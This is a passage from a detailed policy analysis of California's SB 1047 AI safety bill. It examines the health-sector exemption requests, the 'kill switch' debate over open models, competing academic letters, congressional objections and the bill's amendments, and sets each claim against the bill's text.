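In an arrangement between those of the two hospitals, a developer might install a closed model in a hospital's own cloud account and keep the right to update or withdraw it. The bill did not define "controlled", so a court might have had to decide whether the shutdown requirement covered that copy.

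### Who asked for the exemption, and what they got

Gillmore does not name the groups that asked for the exemption. One of them was probably California Life Sciences, a trade association that the June committee analysis lists as "oppose unless amended", meaning it would have dropped its opposition in return for particular changes. But the committee quoted only the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress in its section on opposing arguments. Gillmore's summary of the health groups' case mentions no particular model and no hospital that depended on one.

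The groups did not get their exemption. The final text made an exception where the bill's requirements conflicted with a federal contract, but none for health care. Unlike the June text, however, it required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure to include systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on public health in the state.

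This may have been a partial answer to the health groups, though electricity and water companies had just as much reason to want it. It would have given Hospital A limited protection, because losing record summaries at one hospital would hardly debilitate public health in California, though losing a model that most of the state's emergency departments relied on might. Even then, the developer only had to consider the disruption, not warn hospitals in advance or keep the service running while they found a replacement. The bill placed no similar duty on cloud companies.

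Still, the sentence required developers to consider "particular covered model derivatives" as well as the whole model. A developer could have run a separate copy for hospitals and written a protocol for turning off only the public chatbot first. The bill allowed a less drastic first step, as long as the developer was able to shut everything down.

A complete exemption would have been difficult to write. Hospitals had no duties under the bill, so the groups were in effect asking it to exempt the companies that supplied them. Those companies' models were general-purpose, and the same servers may handle requests from hospitals and from everyone else. Exempting any model that hospitals used would probably have exempted almost every covered model. An exemption for separate hospital copies would have been more workable, since a developer could have kept those running while it dealt with misuse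 elsewhere.

The health sector later made a similar request about AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems (software that makes or assists decisions about people). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that rewrote SB 1047's shutdown clause, wrote the bill. California Life Sciences, the California Medical Association and others asked for an exemption for "health care entities" in a letter published by the California Hospital Association. They warned that without the exemption, patients might lose access to the best available technologies.

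By August 2026, amendments to AB 1018 treated organisations covered by the federal medical privacy law differently, according to the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 1018* (2026). The coalition remained opposed because health care providers would still have had to tell patients when an AI system had "facilitated" an important decision. Hospitals are easier to exempt from a law like this, which regulates how organisations use AI, than from one that regulates the developer of a general model.

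### The "kill switch" and open models

Opponents often called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", which suggests a mechanism inside the model that someone else can trigger after a user has downloaded it. No developer could have guaranteed that such a mechanism would work, because anyone with the parameters can modify the model. If the bill had required one, publishing a covered model would have been nearly impossible.

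The committee staff wrote in June that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". Three days after the hearing, Y Combinator warned of a de facto ban on open-source development. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Representative Zoe Lofgren both used the kill-switch argument in August. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener repeated to Lofgren his assurance from May that the duty to be able to shut a model down ended once the developer had released it, and the bill's definition of shutdown supports him.

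Critics kept making this argument after his reply. In September Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the bill required companies to "code in" an off switch. He thought this would be especially hard for open-source developers, who cannot track changes to their code or make sure the switch still works. He was right about the technical problem, but by then the bill did not require them to solve it. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, written after the veto, still lists "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among its objections.

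Lemley also acknowledged that amendments had reduced the harm to open source, but said compliance would still be a significant burden. That claim is easier to defend, because the duty of care for derivatives could still have led a cautious company to keep its best model on its own servers. The shutdown clause would not have caused that, and in one respect it favoured open models, because a hospital could protect itself from a shutdown by downloading one.

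Companies that built products on hosted models had more reason to worry about the clause, as a16z had pointed out. A start-up could have lost its product because another customer misused the model, so investors might have hesitated to fund it and hospitals might have hesitated to buy from it.

But anyone who builds on a hosted model already runs much of this risk, because the developer can retire the model, suspend an account or suffer an outage. SB 1047 would have added the possibility of a court order, and perhaps made developers quicker to shut a model down for fear of penalties.

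The final text would also have required developers to publish their safety protocols, including the conditions for a full shutdown, although they could have redacted trade secrets and details that might endanger public safety. A hospital or its supplier could have read the protocol before relying on the model and arranged a backup.

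## August 2024: academic researchers on both sides

Trade groups and investors had warned for months that SB 1047 would damage academic research. In the week of 5 August 2024, academics made the same argument, while four well-known professors wrote in support of the bill. Both groups were discussing the version that preceded Wiener's last major amendments on 15 August.

### The statement from seven University of California campuses

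Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses (Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz) signed a statement against the bill, as did postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, which led a business coalition against the bill, publicised the statement that week. *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page by Context Fund, another opponent, lists what appears to be the same statement and counts 43 academics from California, 21 from elsewhere and six people from industry.

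The signatories predicted that the bill would "hamper economic dynamism" for the sake of "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". Their objections about research deserve more attention than this economic prediction, because graduate students in machine learning know which models they use but have no special knowledge of California's economy.

They feared above all that companies would publish fewer open-weight models. If a student studying why a language model invents references has the model's parameters, she can record what happens inside it as it writes, alter one part and run it again. If she can only send questions to a company's server, she sees only the answers, and the company may replace the model before anyone can repeat her experiment. Mozilla (2024) made a similar case in a letter of 8 August with EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, and Hugging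 Face, a company that hosts them. They wrote that open models make research more accessible to universities and let outsiders test a model's risks.

The bill placed no duties on the student, whose experiments would have stayed far below the fine-tuning threshold. It could have hurt her only if a company such as Meta decided not to publish its next model. The signatories were therefore predicting how companies would behave, and neither CalChamber nor Context Fund quotes them naming a release that a company had cancelled or postponed.

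The signatories also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Tests for dangerous abilities were immature. A model that fails to help a tester design a weapon may still help someone who asks more skilfully. A month later, *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) made a better understanding of AI risks its first priority. Poor tests make it harder to know whether publishing a powerful model is safe, which some people gave as a reason for wanting the bill, and they are not evidence that the risk is low.

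For open models, though, poor tests made the legal problem worse. A company that can't measure a risk reliably will struggle to convince a court that it took sensible precautions, so its lawyers may prefer to keep the model private. But the bill would also have made the largest developers run more tests and record the results, which might have produced some of the missing science.

CalChamber summarises the signatories' other main objection only as "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". The signatories presumably meant that the bill spared the open models of 2024 but would cover their successors. Lennart Heim, who had co-written the paper on compute thresholds, told TIME in June that the bill would cover no existing system. But Llama 3.1 was already above 3 × 10^25 operations, and at the fourfold yearly growth a16z had cited, a successor could have passed 10^26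 within about a year.

The signatories were probably right that the exemption would not last for the best open models, but models that already existed would have stayed exempt. A laboratory that had downloaded Llama 3.1 could have kept using it indefinitely, which is enough for a lot of research and nearly all teaching. Researchers who study abilities that only the newest models have, including many safety researchers, had the most to lose.

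Some academics made broader claims. Context Fund quotes a separate letter in which Caltech staff and alumni called the bill "a significant threat to our ability to advance research". It also quotes Kenneth Stanley, a former computer science professor, who worried that researchers would "feel unsafe trying out ideas" because they might be held responsible for merely trying to train a model. Stanley was reacting to the February requirement to assess a model before training it, which Wiener had since removed. Even under the February text, hardly any researchers were training models with 10^26 operations.

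Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, complained instead that the bill would "empower people with more resources". He was worried about the power of large companies, and his argument didn't depend on the bill imposing any duties on universities.

None of the academics whom Context Fund quotes predicted that the bill would prevent a medical treatment from being developed. Neither did Ethan Fast, even though he co-founded a company that builds AI models of T-cell receptors, the molecules that immune cells use to recognise infections. He objected only that the bill was too broad and criminalised model development.

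### Fei-Fei Li's essay

Fei-Fei Li co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and created ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current AI boom. On 6 August, Li (2024) published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…* in Fortune. Her essay became the best-known academic criticism of the bill, and Nancy Pelosi soon relied on it.

Li began with liability, writing that the bill would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. She added that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. But the bill did not require developers to foresee everything, and it would not have covered budding coders, because they do not spend $100 million on a training run. Li's prediction that developers would "pull back and act defensively" is more believable for the few large companies that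 the bill did cover.

She next argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open source because programmers would fear that the programs they had downloaded might be deleted. The argument was out of date, because by August the shutdown duty no longer covered downloaded copies.

In the same passage Li credited the open-source community with innovations "ranging from GPS to MRIs to the internet itself". Magnetic resonance imaging is the only medical technology she mentions in the essay, and it is a poor example. It came out of physics and chemistry research published in the 1970s, and manufacturers mostly run their scanners on proprietary software. GPS was an American military project. Li may have been thinking of the open-source programs that many researchers use to analyse brain scans, or of the older habit of sharing scientific results. Both have helped medicine a great deal, but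 SB 1047 did not regulate scientific papers or image-processing software, and Li did not identify any medical project that needed a covered model.

She then asked how universities would train "the next generation of AI leaders" without "the proper models and data", and concluded that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI".

This was a large exaggeration. Students could still have studied every open model that existed in 2024 and any later one below the threshold. The bill also had nothing to do with access to data. Li could reasonably have predicted that universities would get fewer of the most advanced open models, or get them later. That would have hurt universities, because they had far less computing power than companies and couldn't train replacements themselves.

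Li called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill. According to Senator Wiener's office, the cluster would have let researchers take part in developing large-scale AI systems. Mozilla and its co-signatories applauded this part of the bill, though they criticized others. Li had some reason to discount it, since it depended on money the legislature had not yet provided. Later in August, eight groups complained in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that CalCompute had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist.

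Li also criticised the bill because it did not cover bias or deepfakes, but a bill about catastrophes can leave other harms to other laws. Her objection is also in some tension with the rest of her essay, since a bill that covered bias too would have applied to many more models, including academic ones.

### Whether a university could have reached the threshold

Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold but argued that if more of the country's investment in AI went to the public sector, "academia would fall under SB-1047's regulation."

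She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. Since June, the bill had covered only models that exceeded both limits, so her description made it sound broader than it was.

Stanford's language-processing group had 68 chips in 2024. If these were Nvidia A100s running day and night at their rated speed, they would have needed about 150 years to perform 10^26 operations and about 45 years to reach the lower threshold for fine-tuning. Meta's planned 350,000 chips could have performed 10^26 operations in under two weeks at the same speed per chip.

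The comparison looks similar in dollars. Wiener's office had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. At that price, everything the Stanford group's chips could compute in a year was worth about $700,000. To reach 10^26 operations, the group would have needed roughly 150 times as much computing and would have had to use it all on one model.

Governments can raise much larger sums. In 2026 Wiener campaigned for SB 895, a bill to ask California's voters to approve a research bond. The University of California's *UC, State Senator Wiener, UAW host rally for California science* gives the proposed amount as $23 billion. By June it was $12 billion, according to UC San Diego's *Support for California Senate Bill 895* (2026). A $100 million training run would cost less than 1 percent of even the smaller sum. The bond was meant for scientific and health research in general, and it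 is hard to imagine the state giving $100 million of it to a single language model. But a determined government could have paid for such a run, so Li's scenario was not absurd.

One detail of the bill helped her argument. It valued computing at market prices, so a university that received free time on a public supercomputer would have had to count that time as if it had paid for it. The bill also created CalCompute, and if it had been large enough to let academics compete with companies, using it could have made them subject to the bill.

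But public clusters usually serve many projects. If California had bought $500 million worth of computing and divided it equally among a hundred research groups, each would have received $5 million worth, a twentieth of the threshold. As computing prices fell, a model would have needed even more computing to reach that threshold. Li's prediction would have come true only if the state had concentrated its money on one or two giant models.

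In that case the bill would have applied only to those projects. A university running one would have needed a safety protocol, tests and eventually an outside audit, which would have been a nuisance but probably a small part of a $100 million budget. It would also have been training a model larger than any known in August 2024. If such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the fact that a university had trained it would not make it less dangerous.

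### The professors who supported the bill

On 7 August four professors wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The others were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which promotes free sharing of creative work.

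Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that developers would assess the risks themselves and would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train or release a model. They added that the bill would not impose strict liability, which would make developers liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken proper care. This description was accurate, and it is quite a good answer to Li's claim about liability.

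They argued for acting because the next generation of AI might help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and because companies were building agents that could act without human direction. They admitted that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", but thought some could emerge within years. The University of California signatories had treated the same uncertainty as a reason not to legislate, and the two groups disagreed more about who should bear the harm from a mistake than about how much anyone knew.

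One of the professors' arguments was weak. They wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". But a company has to pay for lawyers, tests and audits whether or not the risk is real. It might also, as the academic opponents feared, keep a harmless model private because it could not be sure how a jury would see it.

On innovation, the professors replied that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, that large developers had already promised many of the same measures, and that Europe and China had stricter rules. NetChoice and its co-signatories countered that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the European Union's AI Act. Both could be right, since a law can be less strict overall and still have a few stricter provisions.

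The professors' reply about innovation addressed the claim that start-ups would leave the state. They did not discuss open models or university research, so their reply did nothing to reassure a researcher who would never train a covered model but wanted to download one.

Bengio addressed part of this on 15 August in a direct reply to Li, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source who did not consider it good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back once it was public.

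The example shows why publishing a model is a bigger decision than offering it online. But SB 1047 was not written for crimes of this kind, however serious, so the example isn't evidence that the bill would have helped. Bengio's point was about what could happen with much more capable models.

Bengio also conceded a point that Li could have used, writing that for open models far more advanced than those of 2024, complying with the bill would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He expected the bill to make some future open releases harder, and he thought it should. He believed a democratic process, not the "most reckless or overconfident" company, should decide when the risks of a release outweigh its benefits. Li regarded fewer open models as a loss to science, and Bengio was prepared to accept some loss for more safety, but neither estimated how large it would be.

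Bengio was less convincing when he said that companies should not "grade their own homework", because he had just praised the bill for relying on companies' own risk assessments. Outside audits and the attorney general's power to sue would have provided some checking, but developers would still have done most of the assessment themselves.

The four professors and Bengio compared AI with medicines, which society has made safer through regulation. The comparison also helps the opponents in one way, since critics of drug regulation have long argued that slow approvals keep useful treatments from patients. But SB 1047 was much lighter than drug law, because it would have let AI developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, whereas a new drug can't be sold until a regulator approves it. The bill was therefore unlikely to cause similar delays, though a cautious developer could have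 chosen to delay a release.

### Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's company

TIME reported on 7 August that Li's new start-up, worth $1 billion, had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against the bill all summer. Fortune introduced Li as a computer scientist and did not mention the company. It should have, because readers were likely to take her for a disinterested academic when she had a business connection with one of the bill's main opponents.

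Most of Li's arguments were about what the bill required, so readers could check them against its text regardless of who had invested in her company. She was wrong about the kill switch and right that academic models fell below the threshold. The investment is more relevant to her prediction that developers would become defensive, because readers could not check that and had to rely on her judgement.

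Li also had other reasons to hold these views. She had been urging President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards public AI research, and a professor who wants more resources for universities has an interest in open models. Dozens of academics, many of them students and postdocs, made the same argument about open releases in the University of California statement. Some of them may also have had ties to industry, but Andreessen Horowitz's stake in Li's company cannot explain why they signed.

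Supporters of the bill also had connections. Fortune added a note to Bengio's essay disclosing that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it. Helping to place an article is different from investing in its author's company. That help doesn't make Bengio's account of the shutdown clause less accurate, and Li's arguments should also be judged on their merits.

### How many academics opposed the bill

Both sides used academics' names to suggest that the experts agreed with them. NetChoice and its co-signatories told Newsom in a letter that "so many California technologists, including academics from world-leading universities," opposed the bill. Their only source was a page by Context Fund, one of the eight groups that signed the letter. Senator Wiener's office advertised that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Citations show that other scientists have used someone's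 work, but they are little evidence of whether that person can predict the effects of a California statute.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, opposed the bill. He was a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun and several Berkeley professors, including Ion Stoica, later signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto. Around the same time, Lessig and other academics called the bill a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk, Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

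Context Fund counted 64 academics on the statement against the bill. The sponsors claimed the support of "over 70 academic researchers" in a press release, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces. Both lists include only people whom campaigners persuaded to sign, and the University of California alone employs thousands of researchers. Neither side cited a survey, so any claim that most academics supported or opposed the bill was a guess.

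*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) includes a table of prominent supporters and opponents, with academics in both columns. It concludes that the split did not follow the usual dividing lines. The table is only a sample, and not a very careful one, since it lists OpenAI as a supporter although the company opposed the bill.

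## August 2024: members of Congress

Nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Most of them warned of harm to start-ups, open models and the state's economy. Zoe Lofgren, who wrote first and in most detail, also warned of harm to science.

### Why they intervened in a state bill

Members of Congress have no vote on California bills and seldom comment on them. Eight members admit that writing to the governor was "somewhat unusual" in Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Lofgren represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She told Wiener she had not expected his bill to move so quickly. He found this "somewhat puzzling", since he had published an outline in September 2023 and the bill had already passed five committees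 and the full Senate.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) gave the fullest explanation in a letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the State Assembly. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who represented Palo Alto, had often defended California's laws, including its privacy laws, against federal interference. But they thought the state should defer to Congress on AI, because only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They also feared that bad regulation would damage America's lead over China.

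Wiener replied that there was hardly anything to defer to. Apart from banning TikTok, he wrote, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Sunny Gandhi, vice-president for political affairs at the sponsor Encode Justice, answered the members in *Setting the Record Straight*, pointing out that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed one of its own. This is a good reply, because although a national law would have been better than fifty different state laws, in August 2024 the House had a task force on AI but no comparable safety law.

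After the veto, Lofgren still called the issue a federal matter (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked the members to pass a federal version of the bill's whistleblower protections, which the members had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

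There was also gossip that Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill for electoral reasons. Politico reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, Pelosi said her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". Nobody outside her office can check that, and her motive doesn't affect whether her criticisms were correct.

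### Immature science and hypothetical harms

Lofgren sent Wiener her letter on 7 August, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published it. She argued that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. She wrote that the bill nonetheless made companies follow guidance that did not yet exist, from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

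Wiener replied on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on preventing misuse of foundation models, and that the largest developers had promised similar precautions to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear. Gandhi added that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory. The bill's February text had told developers to follow official guidance, so Lofgren may have been relying on an old description. Gandhi also wrote that NIST had "released guidance", without mentioning that it was a draft.

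Lofgren was right that there was no settled standard. The companies' promises show that they thought they could run useful tests, but they risked losing some goodwill if they broke those promises, whereas they could have been sued for failing to satisfy SB 1047. Wiener's approach at least allowed the standard to change as tests improved.

Lofgren also thought the bill focused on the wrong harms. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Wiener replied by listing nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes in election advertising and automated decisions. California usually deals with such problems in separate bills, and about 30 AI bills were still alive in that session, so it made little sense to fault this one for leaving out what the others covered.

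He rightly said that the bill was about severe harms, such as new pathogens or an attack that shuts down the power grid, and did not depend on AI threatening human existence. But his claim that the catastrophic risks were "well-documented" was weaker, because his evidence was largely forecasts. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected that AI models would soon be able to create novel pathogens, and cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about their own models.

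Gandhi made a stronger claim, writing that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". A federal report from July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found that no current model, open or closed, helped with such weapons more than information already on the internet did. Both claims can be true only if "practical assistance" includes help no better than a search engine's.

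Lofgren therefore described the existing models more accurately. But SB 1047 was meant for larger models that nobody had trained yet, and GPT-4's harmlessness is weak evidence about those. Researchers could measure how much later models added to biological risk only after the veto, once those models existed.

### Open models and "scientific development"

Lofgren wrote that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies publish them. She argued that SB 1047 would make the original developer liable when somebody else misused a published model, and that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." Like Li, she used the outdated argument about kill switches.

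Turning from business to science, Lofgren wrote that most of the discoveries behind current AI came from "open source and open science", and she ended by warning that the bill would not be good for "scientific development". Her example, like Midha's, was the transformer, which the bill would not have discouraged anyone from publishing. The bill could have affected research that needs the parameters of a very large trained model, but she did not describe any such research.

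Her letter makes no medical claim and mentions no disease, treatment or biological research project. It therefore supports the warnings about open models and lost research, but not the warning about cures.

Wiener corrected her on the shutdown requirement, repeated that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, and mentioned CalCompute, which she already supported. He did not really answer her prediction about open models, so researchers could not learn from his reply whether Meta would keep publishing its best models.

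Gandhi tried to answer this concern, writing that if another developer spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, responsibility for safety would pass to that developer. This would have done little to reassure a company that feared being blamed for other people's versions, because the original company would still be responsible for all cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Gandhi also omitted the separate computing threshold for fine-tuning.

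### What the federal report on open models supported

Lofgren conceded that the dangers of publishing powerful models might justify the bill's precautions, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited the July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered the report, which drew on 332 public comments. Lofgren accurately summarised its advice that the government should not restrict open models for the time being but should monitor them for risks.

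The NTIA's conclusion was more balanced than her use of it. The agency did not have enough evidence to decide either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) limits the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", and the agency concedes that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future releases, the only ones SB 1047 would have applied to.

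The NTIA also warned that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after a developer had released the model, when nobody could take it back. That is a reason to test models before release, as the bill required. The agency recommended that the government compel audits and disclosures from developers of powerful models "if appropriate", and SB 1047 required both. But the report did not fully support either side. The NTIA was advising the federal government, and its recommendation to collect evidence through audits did not endorse liability for modified copies.

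The NTIA report contains an argument about medicine that Lofgren did not use. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send patients' data to the developer, and the NTIA thought this could be important for confidentiality in health care. It also listed health care and "biomedical innovations" among the areas where researchers could use open models for the public good. It discussed these in general terms and did not identify a treatment that depended on an open model.

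When the agency counted the benefits of open models, it excluded any that people could get equally well from a closed model, a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters or some other technology. It also questioned how much open models alone would help AI research, because researchers also need computing power and training data. The same caution applies to the warning about lost cures, because a medical laboratory might have an adequate substitute for an open model.

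### Meta's decision in Europe

Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". She wrote that this was "not entirely speculative", because Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models in Europe "due to their precautionary rules".

Meta had indeed blamed this decision, which a16z had also cited against the bill, on an "unpredictable" regulatory environment in the European Union. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the problem was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, not its AI Act. Meta wanted to train on public posts by European Facebook and Instagram users. It had sent users more than 2 billion notifications about this, but had to pause the training in June and was waiting for regulators to explain what the law allowed. In *Meta*, heise online was less sure of the cause and thought the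 AI Act or the EU's Digital Markets Act might also have played a part.

Meta still planned to offer Europeans a larger text-only model. It also planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical data protection law. Meta told Axios that it did not face the same uncertainty there.

So if Axios was right, Lofgren chose a poor example of a safety rule leading a company to withhold a model, because SB 1047 did not regulate the use of people's posts as training data. The case still supports a narrower version of her argument, that a company may withhold an open model when it cannot predict how officials will interpret a law. The difference between Britain and the EU is good evidence for this, and SB 1047's standards were also open to interpretation. Meta also said that European companies would be unable to use the model despite its open licence. A laboratory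 that obeys its licences can therefore lose access to a model that people elsewhere download freely.

Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based or trained its models. Moving to Texas would not have exempted Meta unless it gave up its Californian customers. If Wiener was right, withholding one model from Californians would not have removed Meta's duties either, as long as it did other business in the state. Meta would have had to comply or keep the model private everywhere. That makes a regional ban like the one in Europe less likely, but keeping a model private would have deprived researchers in every state of it.

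Wiener and Gandhi concentrated on whether companies would leave California. Wiener wrote that similar predictions, including those about the state's privacy law, had "consistently proven false", though he gave no figures. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, as saying that reasonable regulation would not drive away the region's technology companies. They were probably right, but a company can stay in California and still stop publishing its models.

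### Khanna, the eight signatories and Pelosi

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* quotes a long extract, in which he calls the bill ineffective and says it would punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses". He wanted legislators to start with labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust measures. He made no argument about medicine or scientific research. Individual entrepreneurs, like the "budding coders" in Li's essay, would rarely have had duties under the bill. They could have suffered indirectly if larger companies had stopped publishing models, but Khanna did not argue this.

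Two days later, he and Lofgren joined Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in asking Newsom to veto the bill. They repeated much of Lofgren's letter, including the warning about models not released in California, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* reproduces passages in which they argued that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Those passages discuss safety methods, deepfakes, the economy and open source but do not mention medicine.

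The eight also raised a privacy concern. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", and that certifying certain outcomes might violate users' rights. The bill required reasonable precautions, not complete control, but a developer trying to show that it had been careful might well have monitored its customers more closely. A hospital or laboratory with confidential data would have disliked that, and the members could have developed this argument much further.

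On 16 August, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024). She referred readers to Lofgren's letter, the letter from the eight members and Li's essay. TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’* reports that she wanted "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". She did not discuss any particular clause or make any claim about medical treatments.

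Wiener replied that the bill required only the largest developers to do basic safety tests, which they had repeatedly promised to do. A law that burdens only the biggest companies would not seem to help them dominate, but it might if they stopped giving their models to smaller rivals and universities. Pelosi's case therefore depended on the prediction that they would stop, which Lofgren had also made and Wiener had not answered.

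Pelosi's seniority gave the opposition political weight, but she added no new evidence. Business groups then used the members' statements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, for example, cites both Lofgren and Khanna. As more prominent people objected, they added few independent reasons to believe the warnings.

### The letter to Speaker Rivas

On the day the eight members wrote to Newsom, an Assembly committee passed the bill with Wiener's last major amendments. In their letter to Rivas four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo praised the "great improvements", especially the new public reporting requirements, but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill.

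The members of Congress now argued that SB 1047 would do little to stop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They wrote that the country should control the physical tools needed to make such weapons, because someone in another state could publish a dangerous version of a model and Californians could download it. The NTIA had likewise noted that making a pathogen takes expertise and laboratory equipment. But controls on equipment do nothing to stop cyberattacks. SB 1047 also placed duties on the company that had trained the original model, which probably did business in California, so the bill did not depend on catching whoever published the altered version.

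The argument also weakens their warning about research. If models published in other states reach Californians over the internet, researchers in California can use them too. If open-source development moved "to another jurisdiction", as Lofgren and Eshoo feared, it would hurt the state's economy but do much less harm to science. They also predicted that developers would stop publishing highly capable models at all, which would be the greater threat to research.

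As evidence that experts disagreed about AI safety, the members of Congress cited work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which they said had "debunked" reports of emergent capabilities, abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The three researchers had argued that many of the sudden jumps came from how people scored the tests. This is a useful correction, but a model that gradually becomes good at something dangerous is still dangerous. Gradual improvement should also make it easier for a developer to see the danger coming.

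The letter contains no medical claim either, though it comes close in a footnote. There Lofgren and Eshoo cited an article in Nature about generative AI in health care and the danger of leaving it under the control of large technology companies. They used the article only to support their fear that the bill would entrench large AI companies, though it could also have supported a medical argument that hospitals need open models to avoid depending on a few suppliers.

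## The final text: would medical and scientific models have been covered?

The bill's sponsors answered most warnings by saying that SB 1047 would affect hardly anyone. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, promised "little or no new duties" for most AI start-ups and for everyone who only builds applications. Readers can check that claim for medical and scientific models by comparing the final text with the computing power such models used.

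The sponsors were right about who would have had duties under the bill for training or fine-tuning a model. But their reply does not settle whether a laboratory with no duties could still have lost access to a model because the bill's duties led a company not to publish it.

### How the bill changed between February and August

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, according to FastDemocracy's list of versions. The changes that matter most here appeared in print on 5 June, 20 June and 19 August.

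| Provision | February | June | Final text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 5 June: over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new model with its own developer | No numerical rule | 5 June: over 25% of the original model's operations; 20 June: at least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
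| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% | Same as February | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Certificates of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
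| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | 20 June: Division under a five-member board | No Division; an existing agency writes the rules and a nine-member board approves them |
| CalCompute | State computing cluster, if funded | Same as February | Plan for a cluster, at the University of California if possible, if funded |

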